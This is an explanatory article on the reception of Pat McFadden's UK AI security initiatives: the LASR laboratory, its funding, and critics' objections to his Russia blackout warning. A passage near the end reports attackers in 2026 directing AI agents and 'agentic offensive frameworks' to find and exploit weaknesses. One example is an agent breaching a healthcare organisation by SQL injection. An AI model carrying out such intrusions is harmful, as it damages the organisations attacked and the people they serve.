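# Reception and criticism of Pat McFadden's AI security initiatives

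## What Pat McFadden announced on AI security

Pat McFadden is a British Labour politician who was the cabinet minister responsible for national security policy from July 2024 to September 2025. In that post he launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of government, universities and industry, and later gave it more money. The loudest criticism of him concerned his language about Russia, especially his claim in the *Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster's speech* launching the lab that Russia "can turn off the lights for millions of people". Security analysts disputed that claim. LASR itself drew little public assessment.

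The few direct remarks on the lab were early and brief. A day after the launch, the trade site Telecoms.com, in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* (2024), called the official announcement "somewhat vague" on national security. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users take a close interest in risks from AI, Nick Marsh wrote that LASR's founding "appears to have largely flown under the radar". Both comments were about how the lab was announced and publicised, not about its research.

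### The post

McFadden was Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. The post's formal duty is to administer the Duchy's estates and rents, but prime ministers attach larger jobs to it. McFadden's was to run the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and leads on some areas of policy. The prime minister is formally the department's most senior minister, but the Chancellor of the Duchy leads it in practice, according to a guide by Civil Service World (2024). The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2024) for the month of LASR's launch places national security under McFadden, including cyber security and state threats (hostile activity by foreign governments).

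The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not McFadden, was responsible for AI policy. DSIT also housed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The previous, Conservative government had presented AISI to Parliament in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a year before LASR existed. The new lab came from the security side of government and joined a field where DSIT already had an institute.

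### The launch in November 2024

McFadden announced LASR on 25 November 2024 at the NATO Cyber Defence Conference at Lancaster House in London. Only a small part of the speech was about AI, and most of it was about Russia, including its attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid and mobile networks, a Russian military unit that had targeted NATO members, and at least nine cyberattacks on NATO states that Russia-aligned groups had claimed. He then proposed three ways to strengthen the alliance's defences: LASR, a project to help countries respond to attacks on their critical infrastructure, and a push for British businesses to "lock their own digital doors".

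McFadden justified the lab by arguing that NATO had adapted before, from nuclear threats to drone warfare, and now had to adapt to AI. He said the technology had immense potential, but hostile states were looking for ways to use it as a weapon. His one concrete example was North Korea, which the previous year had become the first state the United States publicly named for using AI in malicious cyber activity. North Korea had tried to use AI to develop malware faster and to scan for security gaps it could exploit. McFadden expected others to follow, and concluded that "we have to stay one step ahead in this new AI arms race".

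The example supports part of this, since it shows a hostile state trying to use AI for hacking. But McFadden did not say whether the attempt had succeeded or how much difference AI had made, and one attempt by one country is weak evidence for a race. He also did not link the lab specifically to Russia, though some of the coverage did. In *Britain, NATO must stay ahead in 'new AI arms race'*, a Reuters report written before he spoke, Piper (2024) described better understanding Russia's use of AI as one of the lab's purposes. Because so much of the speech was about Moscow, listeners could easily take the lab as another measure against Russia.

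The money came from the Integrated Security Fund (ISF), which the then prime minister, Keir Starmer (2026), described to Parliament as "the UK's cross-Government national security fund". McFadden rounded the £8.22 million to £8.2 million. The government called the model "catalytic", meaning that a small public investment was intended to draw in private money. *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference*, from the trade body ADS, repeats the official description of the £8.22 million as an initial round "inviting further investment and collaboration from industry". The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* says that "substantial industry participation" is expected but gives no target figure, which makes it hard to judge later whether the model worked.

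### One lab or several institutions

In the speech, McFadden said the government was launching the lab "at the University of Oxford", but the partners describe it differently. In its launch notice, LASR (2024) named the UK government, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal as partners, and it replaced the words about Oxford with an ellipsis when quoting McFadden's announcement. Oxford claimed "a lead role", in collaboration with the Turing Institute and the government.

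The full list is longer. Markson (2024), in *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, reported ten partner organisations, six of them parts of government:

- the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office
- DSIT
- GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency
- the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ and is the UK's technical authority on cyber security
- the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation
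- AISI

Oxford's notice lists only eight names and leaves out AISI and the defence laboratory. The government also wanted to work with similar bodies abroad, starting with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

*Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) distinguishes the government bodies from four "delivery partners", which do most of the visible work. The table is based on the partners' own accounts, mainly LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*.

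| Partner | Its part in LASR |
| --- | --- |
| University of Oxford | Five science departments support a first group of ten doctoral students. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies AI supply chains and how well prepared countries are. |
| Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science | Its defence and security programme does research for LASR and arranges further research at universities in the UK and close allied countries. |
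| Queen's University Belfast | Its Centre for Secure Information Technologies works with companies to develop and demonstrate security technologies that use AI. |
| Plexal | It brings in start-ups, large companies and investors, and helps to get research to market. |
| UK government | It works with commercial partners to turn research into "dual-use" tools, which have both civilian and military uses. |

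Judging by the table, LASR looks more like a funding network with a shared name than a university laboratory with a director and a research programme, which is what McFadden's phrase literally suggests. Oxford trains the network's doctoral students. LASR treats the government as a single partner and does not set out separately what GCHQ, AISI and the defence laboratory each contribute, even though their work is the most likely to overlap with its own.

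### Security and safety

LASR's stated purpose is better "detection, disruption and deterring of threats to and from AI". The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* uses similar wording, "risks to and from AI". AI security, as the term is used here, covers both kinds of threat. In a threat from AI, somebody uses AI to attack something else, as North Korea tried to do. A threat to AI is an attack on the AI system itself. For example, a criminal might slip false records into the data that a bank's fraud-detection model learns from, so that the model fails to flag his transfers.

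AI safety is the prevention of serious harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intends. Suppose a company tells an AI system running its chemical plant to keep costs down, and the system switches off a cooling pump because it is expensive to run. A lab that looked only for adversaries could miss this case, because nobody broke in or wanted an accident.

AI safety and AI security overlap. A model that can give useful help with a biological weapon worries both safety researchers and security officials. When the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it told the UK Parliament that the institute would concentrate on risks of this kind and would work with LASR. But the distinction still matters for understanding McFadden's critics, because someone who objects that the government neglects AI safety is not necessarily criticising LASR's work.

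### The CYBERUK speech in May 2025

By the time McFadden spoke about LASR again, the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a January 2025 programme to raise economic growth through AI computing capacity, adoption and investment. McFadden had also shifted his emphasis towards growth. He gave the speech *Cyber is a poster child for growth* (2025) on 7 May at CYBERUK, a large cyber security conference in Manchester, a few weeks after serious attacks on the retailers M&S, the Co-op and Harrods. He called the attacks organised crime and conceded that he could not describe the government's own systems as "bombproof". But he did not use the phrase "arms race", and he mainly argued that cyber security was an industry worth backing, with more than 2,000 businesses, about 67,000 jobs and revenue above £13 billion.

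McFadden had better evidence about the threat this time. The NCSC had received almost 2,000 reports of cyberattacks in the previous year. It deemed 90 of them significant and put 12 in the most severe class, three times as many as the year before. These figures cover cyberattacks in general, not specifically those that used AI. McFadden also announced that the government was declassifying an intelligence assessment on AI. According to his summary, AI will make cyberattacks more frequent and more intense over the next few years. The assessment is a broader basis for policy than the North Korean case because it describes a trend rather than one incident. But it is still a forecast, and in the speech he gave its conclusion without the reasoning or any estimate of how large the increase will be.

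In a short passage on LASR, McFadden committed an extra £7 million to its research over the next financial year, bringing the public money announced for it to just over £15 million. He also announced a partnership with Cisco, the American networking equipment maker. Cisco would work with GCHQ and the NCSC, run "challenges" across the country and build a demonstrator in the North West of England to show how scientists and entrepreneurs could manage AI security risks together. According to the accompanying press release, *Cyber sector is target for growth*, the partnership was LASR's first collaboration of its kind and one that others could follow.

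Cisco was therefore the first large company McFadden could cite as a sign that the catalytic model was working. It is unclear how strong a sign this was, because he listed things Cisco would do but did not say how much money, if any, it would contribute.

Then he reported what the lab had done since November. McFadden listed:

- ten PhDs at Oxford
- an in-house team of nine researchers at the Turing Institute
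- research at eight other universities, among them Queen's University Belfast and Lancaster

All of this is funding for people and projects, not findings, tools or fixed flaws. That is about what one should expect after six months, since a doctorate takes years. The ten PhDs match the ten students Oxford had announced at the start, so that part of the plan was on course. The eight universities are perhaps more informative, because only Queen's among them was a founding partner, which means the money had spread well beyond the original four delivery partners.

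McFadden's description of the lab had also changed slightly. In November, its task was to assess AI's impact on national security. In May, the aim was to speed up research into "how AI can protect our national security", which makes AI sound more like a tool of defence than something that needs defending. Both aims fit LASR's broad remit, but they would lead to different research and different tests of success.

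### Who holds the brief now

McFadden's responsibilities began to shrink before he left the Cabinet Office. In June 2025 Starmer moved cyber security for government and the public sector from the Cabinet Office to DSIT (*Machinery of Government*). On 5 September 2025 McFadden became Work and Pensions Secretary, and Darren Jones replaced him as Chancellor of the Duchy while remaining Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister. Dan Jarvis, the Security Minister, joined the Cabinet Office the next day, with responsibilities that included the ISF and cyber security. When asked that autumn about a minister for homeland security, Jarvis said that the Chief Secretary, a post Jones held, had overall responsibility for national security (*National Security*, 2025).

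The brief has since changed hands again. Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, made Louise Haigh Chancellor of the Duchy and kept McFadden in his post. Jarvis, who had spent a few weeks as defence secretary, returned as Security Minister a day later and coordinates national security policy from the Cabinet Office. McFadden now works on welfare and employment. His *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review* (2026), delivered to the Commons on 17 November, gave the government's response to a report on young people out of work.

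Burnham also broke up DSIT, one of LASR's founding partners. Under the July 2026 *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which had already taken over management of the ISF in April. Cyber security policy moved to the enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated across the two departments, and named AISI and the NCSC as bodies that depend on close collaboration. She was discussing Burnham's reorganisation rather than McFadden's lab, but both bodies are LASR partners.

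## Security analysts on the November 2024 speech

Security analysts responded to McFadden's speech within days, and nearly all of them objected to his claim about Russia turning off the lights. The Record's *UK minister criticized over ‘hyperbolic’ speech on Russia’s cyber capabilities* quoted four critics. Kevin Riehle, a lecturer at Brunel University London and former US counterintelligence analyst, called the speech "ridiculous". The other three worked on cyber security at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. James Sullivan, who directed its cyber research, called the speech "a step backwards", and the research fellows Jamie MacColl and Louise Marie Hurel criticised the speech's language in more detail.

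Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, compared McFadden's comments to shouting "cybergeddon", according to *Experts Urge Sober Assessment of Russian Hacking* (Asokan, 2024). Chatham House published a longer response, *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), by Joyce Hakmeh, then deputy director of its International Security Programme.

The four people in The Record's article were judging McFadden's choice of words, which specialists can do well at short notice. The article does not mention LASR, so their comments are not evidence about whether the lab was a good idea. Three of the four were colleagues, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had come from different institutions.

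### Did McFadden exaggerate?

MacColl said the claim was "not grounded in reality" and probably reflected a misunderstanding of what offensive cyber operations can achieve. Sullivan called it a "Hollywood scenario". He said that the damage from cyber incidents over the past decade had been "gradual and insidious", and that attacks too small to start a war could still have strategic consequences. Ciaran Martin similarly described intimidation, spying that puts Britain at a disadvantage, and "low-level but painful disruption".

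The dispute is about the scale and duration of a blackout. The critics cannot have meant that a cyberattack is unable to cause one, because hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. McFadden did not say how many customers had lost power in any attack, or for how long. He spoke of "millions" of people twice, once in claiming that Russia could turn off their lights and once in describing Ukrainians who had already lost mobile communication, presumably in attacks that included the one on the mobile operator Kyivstar in December 2023.

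Disabling a phone network does not show that an attacker could black out as many homes, because a power grid uses different equipment and recovers differently. Chatham House noted that Russian hackers had disabled crucial infrastructure "for short periods" but had not caused the systemic collapse that some people feared. Conventional weapons remained the main means of fighting. McFadden was therefore right that a cyberattack can cut off power, but he offered no support for his claim that one could affect millions.

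Dan Marks, RUSI's research fellow for energy security, took a milder view. RUSI's *‘Russia can turn the lights off’* (2024), which reproduces part of a Guardian article, quotes him as saying of the warning, "I don't think it's hyperbole". But he also called the UK grid "pretty resilient" and spoke only of Russia's potential to "do damage and cause problems". That falls somewhat short of a blackout for millions, so his view was closer to his colleagues' than the first quotation suggests.

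Ciaran Martin had himself warned in January 2018, when he ran the NCSC, that a serious attack on Britain's vital infrastructure was a matter of "when, not if" (ITPro's *Russian cyber attack would cripple UK infrastructure, warns defence secretary* (2018)). The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the same report described the United States and France as having already suffered this kind of attack, so "serious" evidently covered much less than a national blackout.

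He later explained why he expected disruption rather than catastrophe. In a comment published by the University of Oxford (2025), he recalled that over six weeks in 2017, North Korea's WannaCry virus and Russia's NotPetya operation caused more than $10 billion in economic harm and disrupted critical services around the world, but he did not consider the damage truly catastrophic. One reason he gave was that people generally do not rely entirely on computers for human safety. For example, hacks and IT failures have grounded whole fleets of aircraft, but aviation still has a good safety record this century.

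### What McFadden actually said about Ukraine

Newspapers and broadcasters previewed the speech the day before McFadden gave it, and part of the argument was about whether he had threatened Britain with blackouts at all. The Herald printed a long extract from the briefed text. It can be compared with the McFadden speech as published:

| Subject | Briefed on 24 November | Delivered on 25 November |
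| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackouts | Russia can "turn the lights off for millions of people" | Russia can "turn off the lights for millions of people" |
| The sentence that ties this to Ukraine | "This is the hidden war Russia is waging with Ukraine" | "that is the hidden war Russia is waging in Ukraine" |
| Russia-aligned groups | They could "wreak havoc on our networks" | They could "wreak havoc" |
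| The threat to NATO | "The threat is real" | "we will not be intimidated by it" |

The delivered speech was slightly calmer than the extract in the Herald, but the blackout claim barely changed, and both versions tied it to Ukraine. Hakmeh acknowledged that McFadden's remarks, as delivered, were "framed in the context of Ukraine's ongoing struggle" and were not an isolated warning about the UK. She could not tell whether he had changed them in response to criticism or the media had failed to report them accurately. The Herald's extract makes a late rewrite unlikely, at least for this passage.

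Some news coverage quoted the speech selectively. Sky News' *Russia ready to hit UK with wave of cyber attacks* (2024) put the blackout quotation in its opening sentence, next to a warning about attacks on Britain, and left out the sentence about the hidden war in Ukraine. GB News placed McFadden's list of British targets directly before the blackout passage, although in the delivered speech it came afterwards. Firstpost kept the link to Ukraine. After the speech, Computer Weekly's *Russian threat actors poised to cripple power grid, UK warns* printed the passage in full, but its headline made the passage sound like a warning of an imminent attack.

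The context is only a partial defence. McFadden made a general claim about what Russia "can" do, and immediately added that Russia had widened its targets to include NATO members. He then listed energy infrastructure among its targets in the UK. A listener could reasonably have taken this as a warning about Britain. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, did so in the House of Lords on 3 December, when he said that McFadden had warned of cyberattacks on "our energy networks" (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd December 2024* (2024)). He did not object to the warning and used it to ask about protection for undersea pipelines and cables.

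Some of the criticism also overstated what McFadden had said. Hurel objected to a scenario in which Russia could carry out a "one-click, nationwide shutdown", but McFadden had not described an attack that easy or complete. The Record's own complaint that he appeared to blur mercenaries, criminals and hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) is partly right. He did call criminals and hacktivists Russia's "unofficial army", but later in the speech he discussed the hacktivists separately from the criminal gangs.

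Neither The Record nor Computer Weekly carried a government reply to the critics. Computer Weekly quoted Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, on the purpose of LASR, but he did not address the complaints about Russia.

### Fear and misplaced attention

Some of the objections would apply even if the blackout claim were accurate. MacColl argued that the language "does Russia's job for it", because Russian intelligence uses cyber operations to create panic and weaken society's resilience. On this view, a minister who tells the public that Moscow can switch off the power gives Moscow some of the benefit of an attack without it having to carry one out. Hurel and Hakmeh made similar arguments, and MacColl concluded that governments should speak about the threat clearly and calmly.

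The mechanism is plausible, but none of the three offered evidence that the speech had frightened anyone. Saying too little can also do harm. MacColl told Computer Weekly that McFadden probably wanted to galvanise NATO members less inclined to take Russia seriously, and to push businesses and infrastructure operators to strengthen their defences. He still thought the speech was at times more hyperbolic than anything a serving minister had said since Gavin Williamson, a Conservative, said that a cyberattack could kill thousands. According to Asokan, Hurel accepted that the government wanted to show it understood the threat, but wanted a more concrete description of it.

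Hakmeh argued mainly that "cyber doom" language distracts from more urgent problems, including ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), espionage and weaknesses in supply chains. She traced this language to the United States in the early 1990s, when people began to warn of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor". She thought the government would do better to spread basic measures such as network security, malware protection and staff training, which British organisations had adopted unevenly.

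McFadden's speech was closer to Hakmeh's priorities than the criticism implies. He talked about espionage against Ukraine and about criminal gangs, urged businesses to improve their own security, and described cyber defence as "unspectacular work". But he never mentioned ransomware, and the headlines focused on his blackout warning. The attacks on British retailers the following spring suggest that Hakmeh's priorities were right.

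### The AI warning since 2024

The critics largely ignored what McFadden said about AI. Computer Weekly did quote Spencer Starkey of SonicWall, who agreed that attackers could exploit AI and recommended using AI to counter them in real time. SonicWall sells cyber security products, so it has an interest in that advice. RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, a more general and sceptical commentary, argues that alarming claims about AI overlook Russia's "disappointing" results in cyber warfare against Ukraine. It compares such claims with the older belief that a "big one" is always around the corner.

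Two of McFadden's predictions can be checked against later events. He predicted that other states would follow North Korea in using AI for hacking, and in May 2025 he forecast that cyberattacks would become more frequent and more intense.

By September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable increase in cyberattacks, according to Alexander Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A patch fixes a flaw that somebody has found, and AI was clearly helping people find flaws, but it was not yet clear that criminals and hostile states were exploiting many more of them.

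That had changed by 24 November 2026, when the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software built for authorised security testing that lets an AI model search for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human direction. They combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems.

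Johnson also reported an example from the security company CrowdStrike that shows how little skill this can take. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found a flaw and exploited it with SQL injection, an old technique that let it send commands to a database.

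The NCSC likewise said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks it had seen was new. The tools the AI agents used gave a typical attacker "no new capability", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026). The attacks had changed in speed, persistence and cost. The frameworks search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure, but they make a lot of noise, which helps defenders detect them. Established good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

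McFadden's forecast about frequency has therefore held up so far, although neither news report gives figures for the size of the rise. His prediction about other states also looks sound. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework attracting the most attention in November. In its annual review that month, the NCSC said that Russia and China would "routinely" use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. It also judged it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then (Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

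The same evidence supports the critics about the likely harm. The NCSC described faster and cheaper use of known weaknesses, which is much closer to Ciaran Martin's "painful disruption" than to a blackout for millions. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because organisations had tolerated vulnerabilities for too long. Horne also used the image of lights going out, but he did so to warn executives that they would have to answer for the consequences of neglecting security.

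It is less clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are still immature. The annual review, however, said that defenders, who control their own systems and can change them, would keep the "structural advantage" if they invested. Project DROMOS, a government pilot, had already used AI to find hundreds of potential security problems in government systems, some of them critical.

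If existing practice can stop nearly all of these attacks, the rise in autumn 2026 is a stronger argument for patching than for new research. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, provides a better case for research. It followed a test in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had not planted a flaw for them to find. The result shows what models can do in a test rather than what attackers have done with them, but preparing for abilities that attackers do not yet use is the sort of work McFadden said LASR was for.

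## Whether the laboratory's funding was enough

Hardly anyone outside government discussed how much funding LASR had. No analyst, parliamentary committee or politician seems to have publicly called the sum too small or defended it. Marsh gave the size of the launch funding without judging it, as did Telecoms.com in *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*.

### What the government spent

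The government announced £8.22 million for LASR in November 2024 and £7 million in May 2025, a total of £15.22 million. The first sum came from the ISF. It is unclear whether the second did, and none of the fund's main budget tables since then has a line for the lab.

That does not show whether LASR still draws on the fund. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) divides spending by theme and by department, so a programme as small as LASR would be counted within a larger category, most likely "cyber and tech", on which the fund spent £124.57 million that year. Jarvis (2025) gave Parliament the allocations for 2025-26, but noted that his table omitted activities exempt from publication. The fund also publishes summaries of individual programmes, but it leaves some out because the work is too sensitive, according to the UK government's *Integrated Security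 Fund (ISF)* (2026).

Jarvis put the fund's total allocation for 2025-26 at £854.82 million, including £99.00 million for cyber and tech. If LASR's £7 million came out of that year's cyber and tech money, it was about 7% of that money and less than 1% of the whole fund.

Whether LASR's starting budget of £8.22 million was enough depends on what the lab was supposed to do with it, and at the start the government had not decided. In December 2024 the Foreign Office was asked in a written question whether the lab would be operational in time to inform the Strategic Defence Review, the government's review of defence policy. Doughty (2024), in *Laboratory for AI Security Research*, replied that the programme "has only just started its work" and would inform "many aspects" of government work. He did not say whether the defence review would be one of them. In a second answer that day, he said the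 government would work with industry and academia to define research priorities, and suggested two possibilities, the role of AI security in critical national infrastructure and how to improve cyber security to take account of AI. Because the research questions were still open, nobody could have said at the time whether the budget was the right amount.

The laboratory's £15.22 million looks sufficient for the activities McFadden listed in May 2025. Suppose a doctoral student costs £45,000 a year and a researcher at the Turing Institute £120,000, including overheads. Ten students for four years would cost £1.8 million, and nine researchers for two years would cost about £2.2 million. That would leave roughly £11 million for the other universities and for work with companies. These costs are assumptions, but they would have to be far too low for the funding to fall short. The funding would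 cover little of the work if the government wanted the lab to build and operate defences for the whole country.

### Comparing LASR with AISI

AISI has far more money than LASR. In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That increase alone is almost eight times the total funding announced for LASR.

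Annual budgets are harder to compare. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, charts DSIT's spending and its 2025 Spending Review settlement in *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), but the charts do not separate AISI from the rest of the department. In DSIT's annual report (2026), the department's most senior official described AISI's size in other terms, saying that it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models.

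Even with exact figures, the comparison would be misleading, because the two bodies have different costs. AISI employs its own specialists and has to test new models as developers release them. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, its staff might build a simulated network and run the model against it many times, paying for the computing each time. A doctoral student studying how an attacker could corrupt a model's training data may be able to use a much smaller model.

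LASR also relies on institutions that already have buildings, supervisors and equipment. GCHQ and the lab's other government partners presumably pay their own staff, so the £15.22 million probably understates the resources available to it.

AISI's Challenge Fund is a better comparison, since it also pays outside researchers. The UK government launched it on 5 March 2025 with £5 million for work on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives a limit of £200,000 per project, so the fund could support 25 projects at that maximum. LASR's announced funding was three times as large, which made it a fairly well funded research programme by that standard, although it also had to pay for work with companies.

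### Did public money attract private money?

At LASR's launch, "catalytic" referred to attracting private investment. The ISF uses the word more broadly. According to the UK government, the fund has a catalytic effect when a programme tests a solution that a department then adopts on a larger scale. It may also attract support from other countries or, in fields such as cyber security, from companies. LASR could therefore meet the fund's definition without raising private money if a department adopted something it had developed.

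The government set no public target for either result. The second question in December 2024 was how industry investment would help LASR develop autonomous cyber tools. Doughty said only that the programme was "designed to facilitate industry investment" and support growth. He gave no amount and did not explain how the investment would work.

Cisco's most visible contribution was to a ten-week programme in 2025 for small firms working on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Plexal led the programme and invited firms to work on protecting the agents, the infrastructure agents use to find one another, and the data they retrieve. It offered successful applicants funding, mentoring and access to tools.

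Plexal did not say who provided the funding. It described the programme as having "support from Cisco", and LASR (2025) credited support from both Cisco and the government. Cisco may have given cash, software, its engineers' time or a mix of these. Support in kind can be valuable, especially to a small company that could not otherwise test its product on a large firm's equipment. But without a figure for Cisco's contribution, it is impossible to say how much private support the public money attracted.

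LASR had already run a programme called LASR Validate, with applications closing in February 2025. It connected small firms with researchers, public officials and companies that had experience of using AI where mistakes are costly. LASR (2024) names the six firms that took part:

- Aeris-UK, which has a simulation tool for analysing vulnerabilities
- eCora, which puts applications in a secure container so that they can run in hostile environments
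- Fendr, which monitors how people use AI tools in order to prevent data leaks
- Fuzzy Labs, which builds open-source tools for putting AI models into use
- Pytilia, which is working on reducing the number of false alerts that AI models generate
- Syncrosis, which has a platform for detecting malicious inputs to AI systems

The list shows that LASR found companies with relevant products, but not that it helped create those products, because the descriptions do not separate what the firms had before the programme from what they developed during it. LASR credits Validate with helping to "surface promising AI security capabilities" and with informing its later programmes, but gives no resulting contracts, sales or investments. Fendr's and Syncrosis's products address AI security quite directly. Fuzzy Labs' tools are more general, so the programme's contribution to security is harder to judge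 in that case.

### How secrecy limits outside judgement

The lack of published results after two years counts less against LASR than it would against most research programmes, because Doughty said at the outset that most of its work would be classified. Doctoral places and programmes for small firms are easy to publicise, but they may not be representative of LASR's other work. If LASR helped GCHQ find a serious flaw in an AI system the government used, publishing the details could help an attacker.

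The same secrecy protects a failed project from criticism. Outside experts cannot check whether classified research repeats published work, whether a university could have done it more cheaply, or whether a shortage of money held it back. Critics would need evidence of a shortage to argue that the £15.22 million was not enough. The secrecy may be one reason no such critic has appeared, although the lab's low profile could explain this just as well.

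Ministers could publish more without revealing methods. The ISF's annual report describes, without technical details, how the fund helped the National Crime Agency infiltrate LockBit, a ransomware group that had attacked thousands of victims, and eventually obtain keys to unlock their data. The UK government states that the fund monitors and evaluates its work at programme level, so officials have presumably assessed LASR if they followed the fund's rules. A short public summary of that assessment would let outsiders judge the lab on more than its budget.

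### The planned cuts to the Integrated Security Fund

The fund that paid for LASR's launch attracted political criticism. In the Liberal Democrats' press release of 16 February, *Govt “dangerously asleep at the wheel” on tackling Russia* (2026), the party's defence spokesperson, James MacCleary, accused ministers of "slashing" the fund's budget for countering Russia just as Vladimir Putin was becoming more aggressive. The party said that spending on Russia, excluding overseas aid, would fall by over 20% between 2026-27 and 2028-29, and that spending on state and cyber threats would be cut by over 10%. It also called for defence spending to reach 3% of GDP by 2030. The press release does not mention LASR.

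The figures came from a written statement that the Security Minister, Jarvis (2026), had made to Parliament six days earlier:

| ISF allocation, £ million | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | Change over the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia, excluding aid | 59.5 | 49.1 | 46.7 | −22% |
| Russia, including aid | 134.5 | 125.8 | 126.1 | −6% |
| Cyber and tech | 118.5 | 107.5 | 100.5 | −15% |
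| State and hybrid threats | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | −10% |
| All national security programmes | 545 | 499 | 471 | −14% |

The party's percentages are right, but its choice of figures makes the cuts look larger. Including aid, the reduction on Russia is about 6%. For cyber and tech, the change depends on the starting year. Its budget rises by about a fifth from £99.00 million in 2025-26 before it falls, and in 2028-29 it is still slightly higher in cash than in 2025-26, though inflation will probably more than cancel out the increase. Every planned year is below the £124.57 million the fund spent on cyber and tech in 2024-25. The government has also reorganised the fund's categories, so comparisons across these years are approximate.

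The ISF will transfer £30 million to the Home Office for national security work in 2026-27, rising to £100 million in 2028-29. That £70 million increase accounts for nearly all of the £74 million fall in the fund's own programmes. The transfer therefore weakens the claim that the government is cutting national security spending. It does not fully answer MacCleary, because Jarvis did not say how much of the money would go on Russia or cyber threats.

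MacCleary's evidence about the threat was also rather old. The press release cites research by the Henry Jackson Society, a foreign policy think tank, which counted seven attacks by Kremlin-backed hackers in 2022 and 27 in January 2023 alone. That steep rise came three years before the budget he was criticising.

The press release includes no government reply, but Jarvis had already made the government's case in his statement. He said the government was concentrating on the most acute threats, which required "greater fiscal discipline" elsewhere. He described Russia and cyber as areas of increasing investment, which fits the rise in cyber funding in 2026-27 but not the decline afterwards. He also said the fund would hold back 20% of the allocations for each of the last two years in case priorities changed, so the later figures are less certain than they appear in the table.

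The UK Parliament's *National Security Strategy (Joint Committee)* page lists a separate inquiry into the ISF's work, which began on 4 February 2026. This was before Jarvis published the allocations, so the inquiry cannot have been a response to them. The committee could ask what LASR achieved, but the inquiry is not itself a criticism of the lab.

The planned cuts might not affect LASR much, even if it still depends on the fund. If it received £7 million a year from the cyber and tech budget and its funding fell by the same 15% as that budget, it would lose about £1 million a year by 2028-29. The published budgets would also allow ministers to protect LASR completely or close it.

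### The money announced in 2026

In April 2026, a year after McFadden announced LASR's extra £7 million at CYBERUK, Jarvis (2026) announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including help for small and medium-sized businesses, in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*. He called AISI "world leading" and invited AI companies to help the government build systems that could automatically find and fix weaknesses in critical networks. He did not mention LASR, although the December 2024 question had associated it with similar autonomous cyber tooling.

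The government announced more measures on 12 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would use AI more widely in its own cyber defences, after two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. It would also consider stronger protections in its cyber security bill and prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, with the NCSC and AISI to work on how to respond. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), called AISI "a brilliant part of the British state".

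Larger sums followed on 24 October, ahead of the Budget. HM Treasury listed four investments under the heading of AI security, and LASR was not among them:

- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- the additional £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
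- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defences

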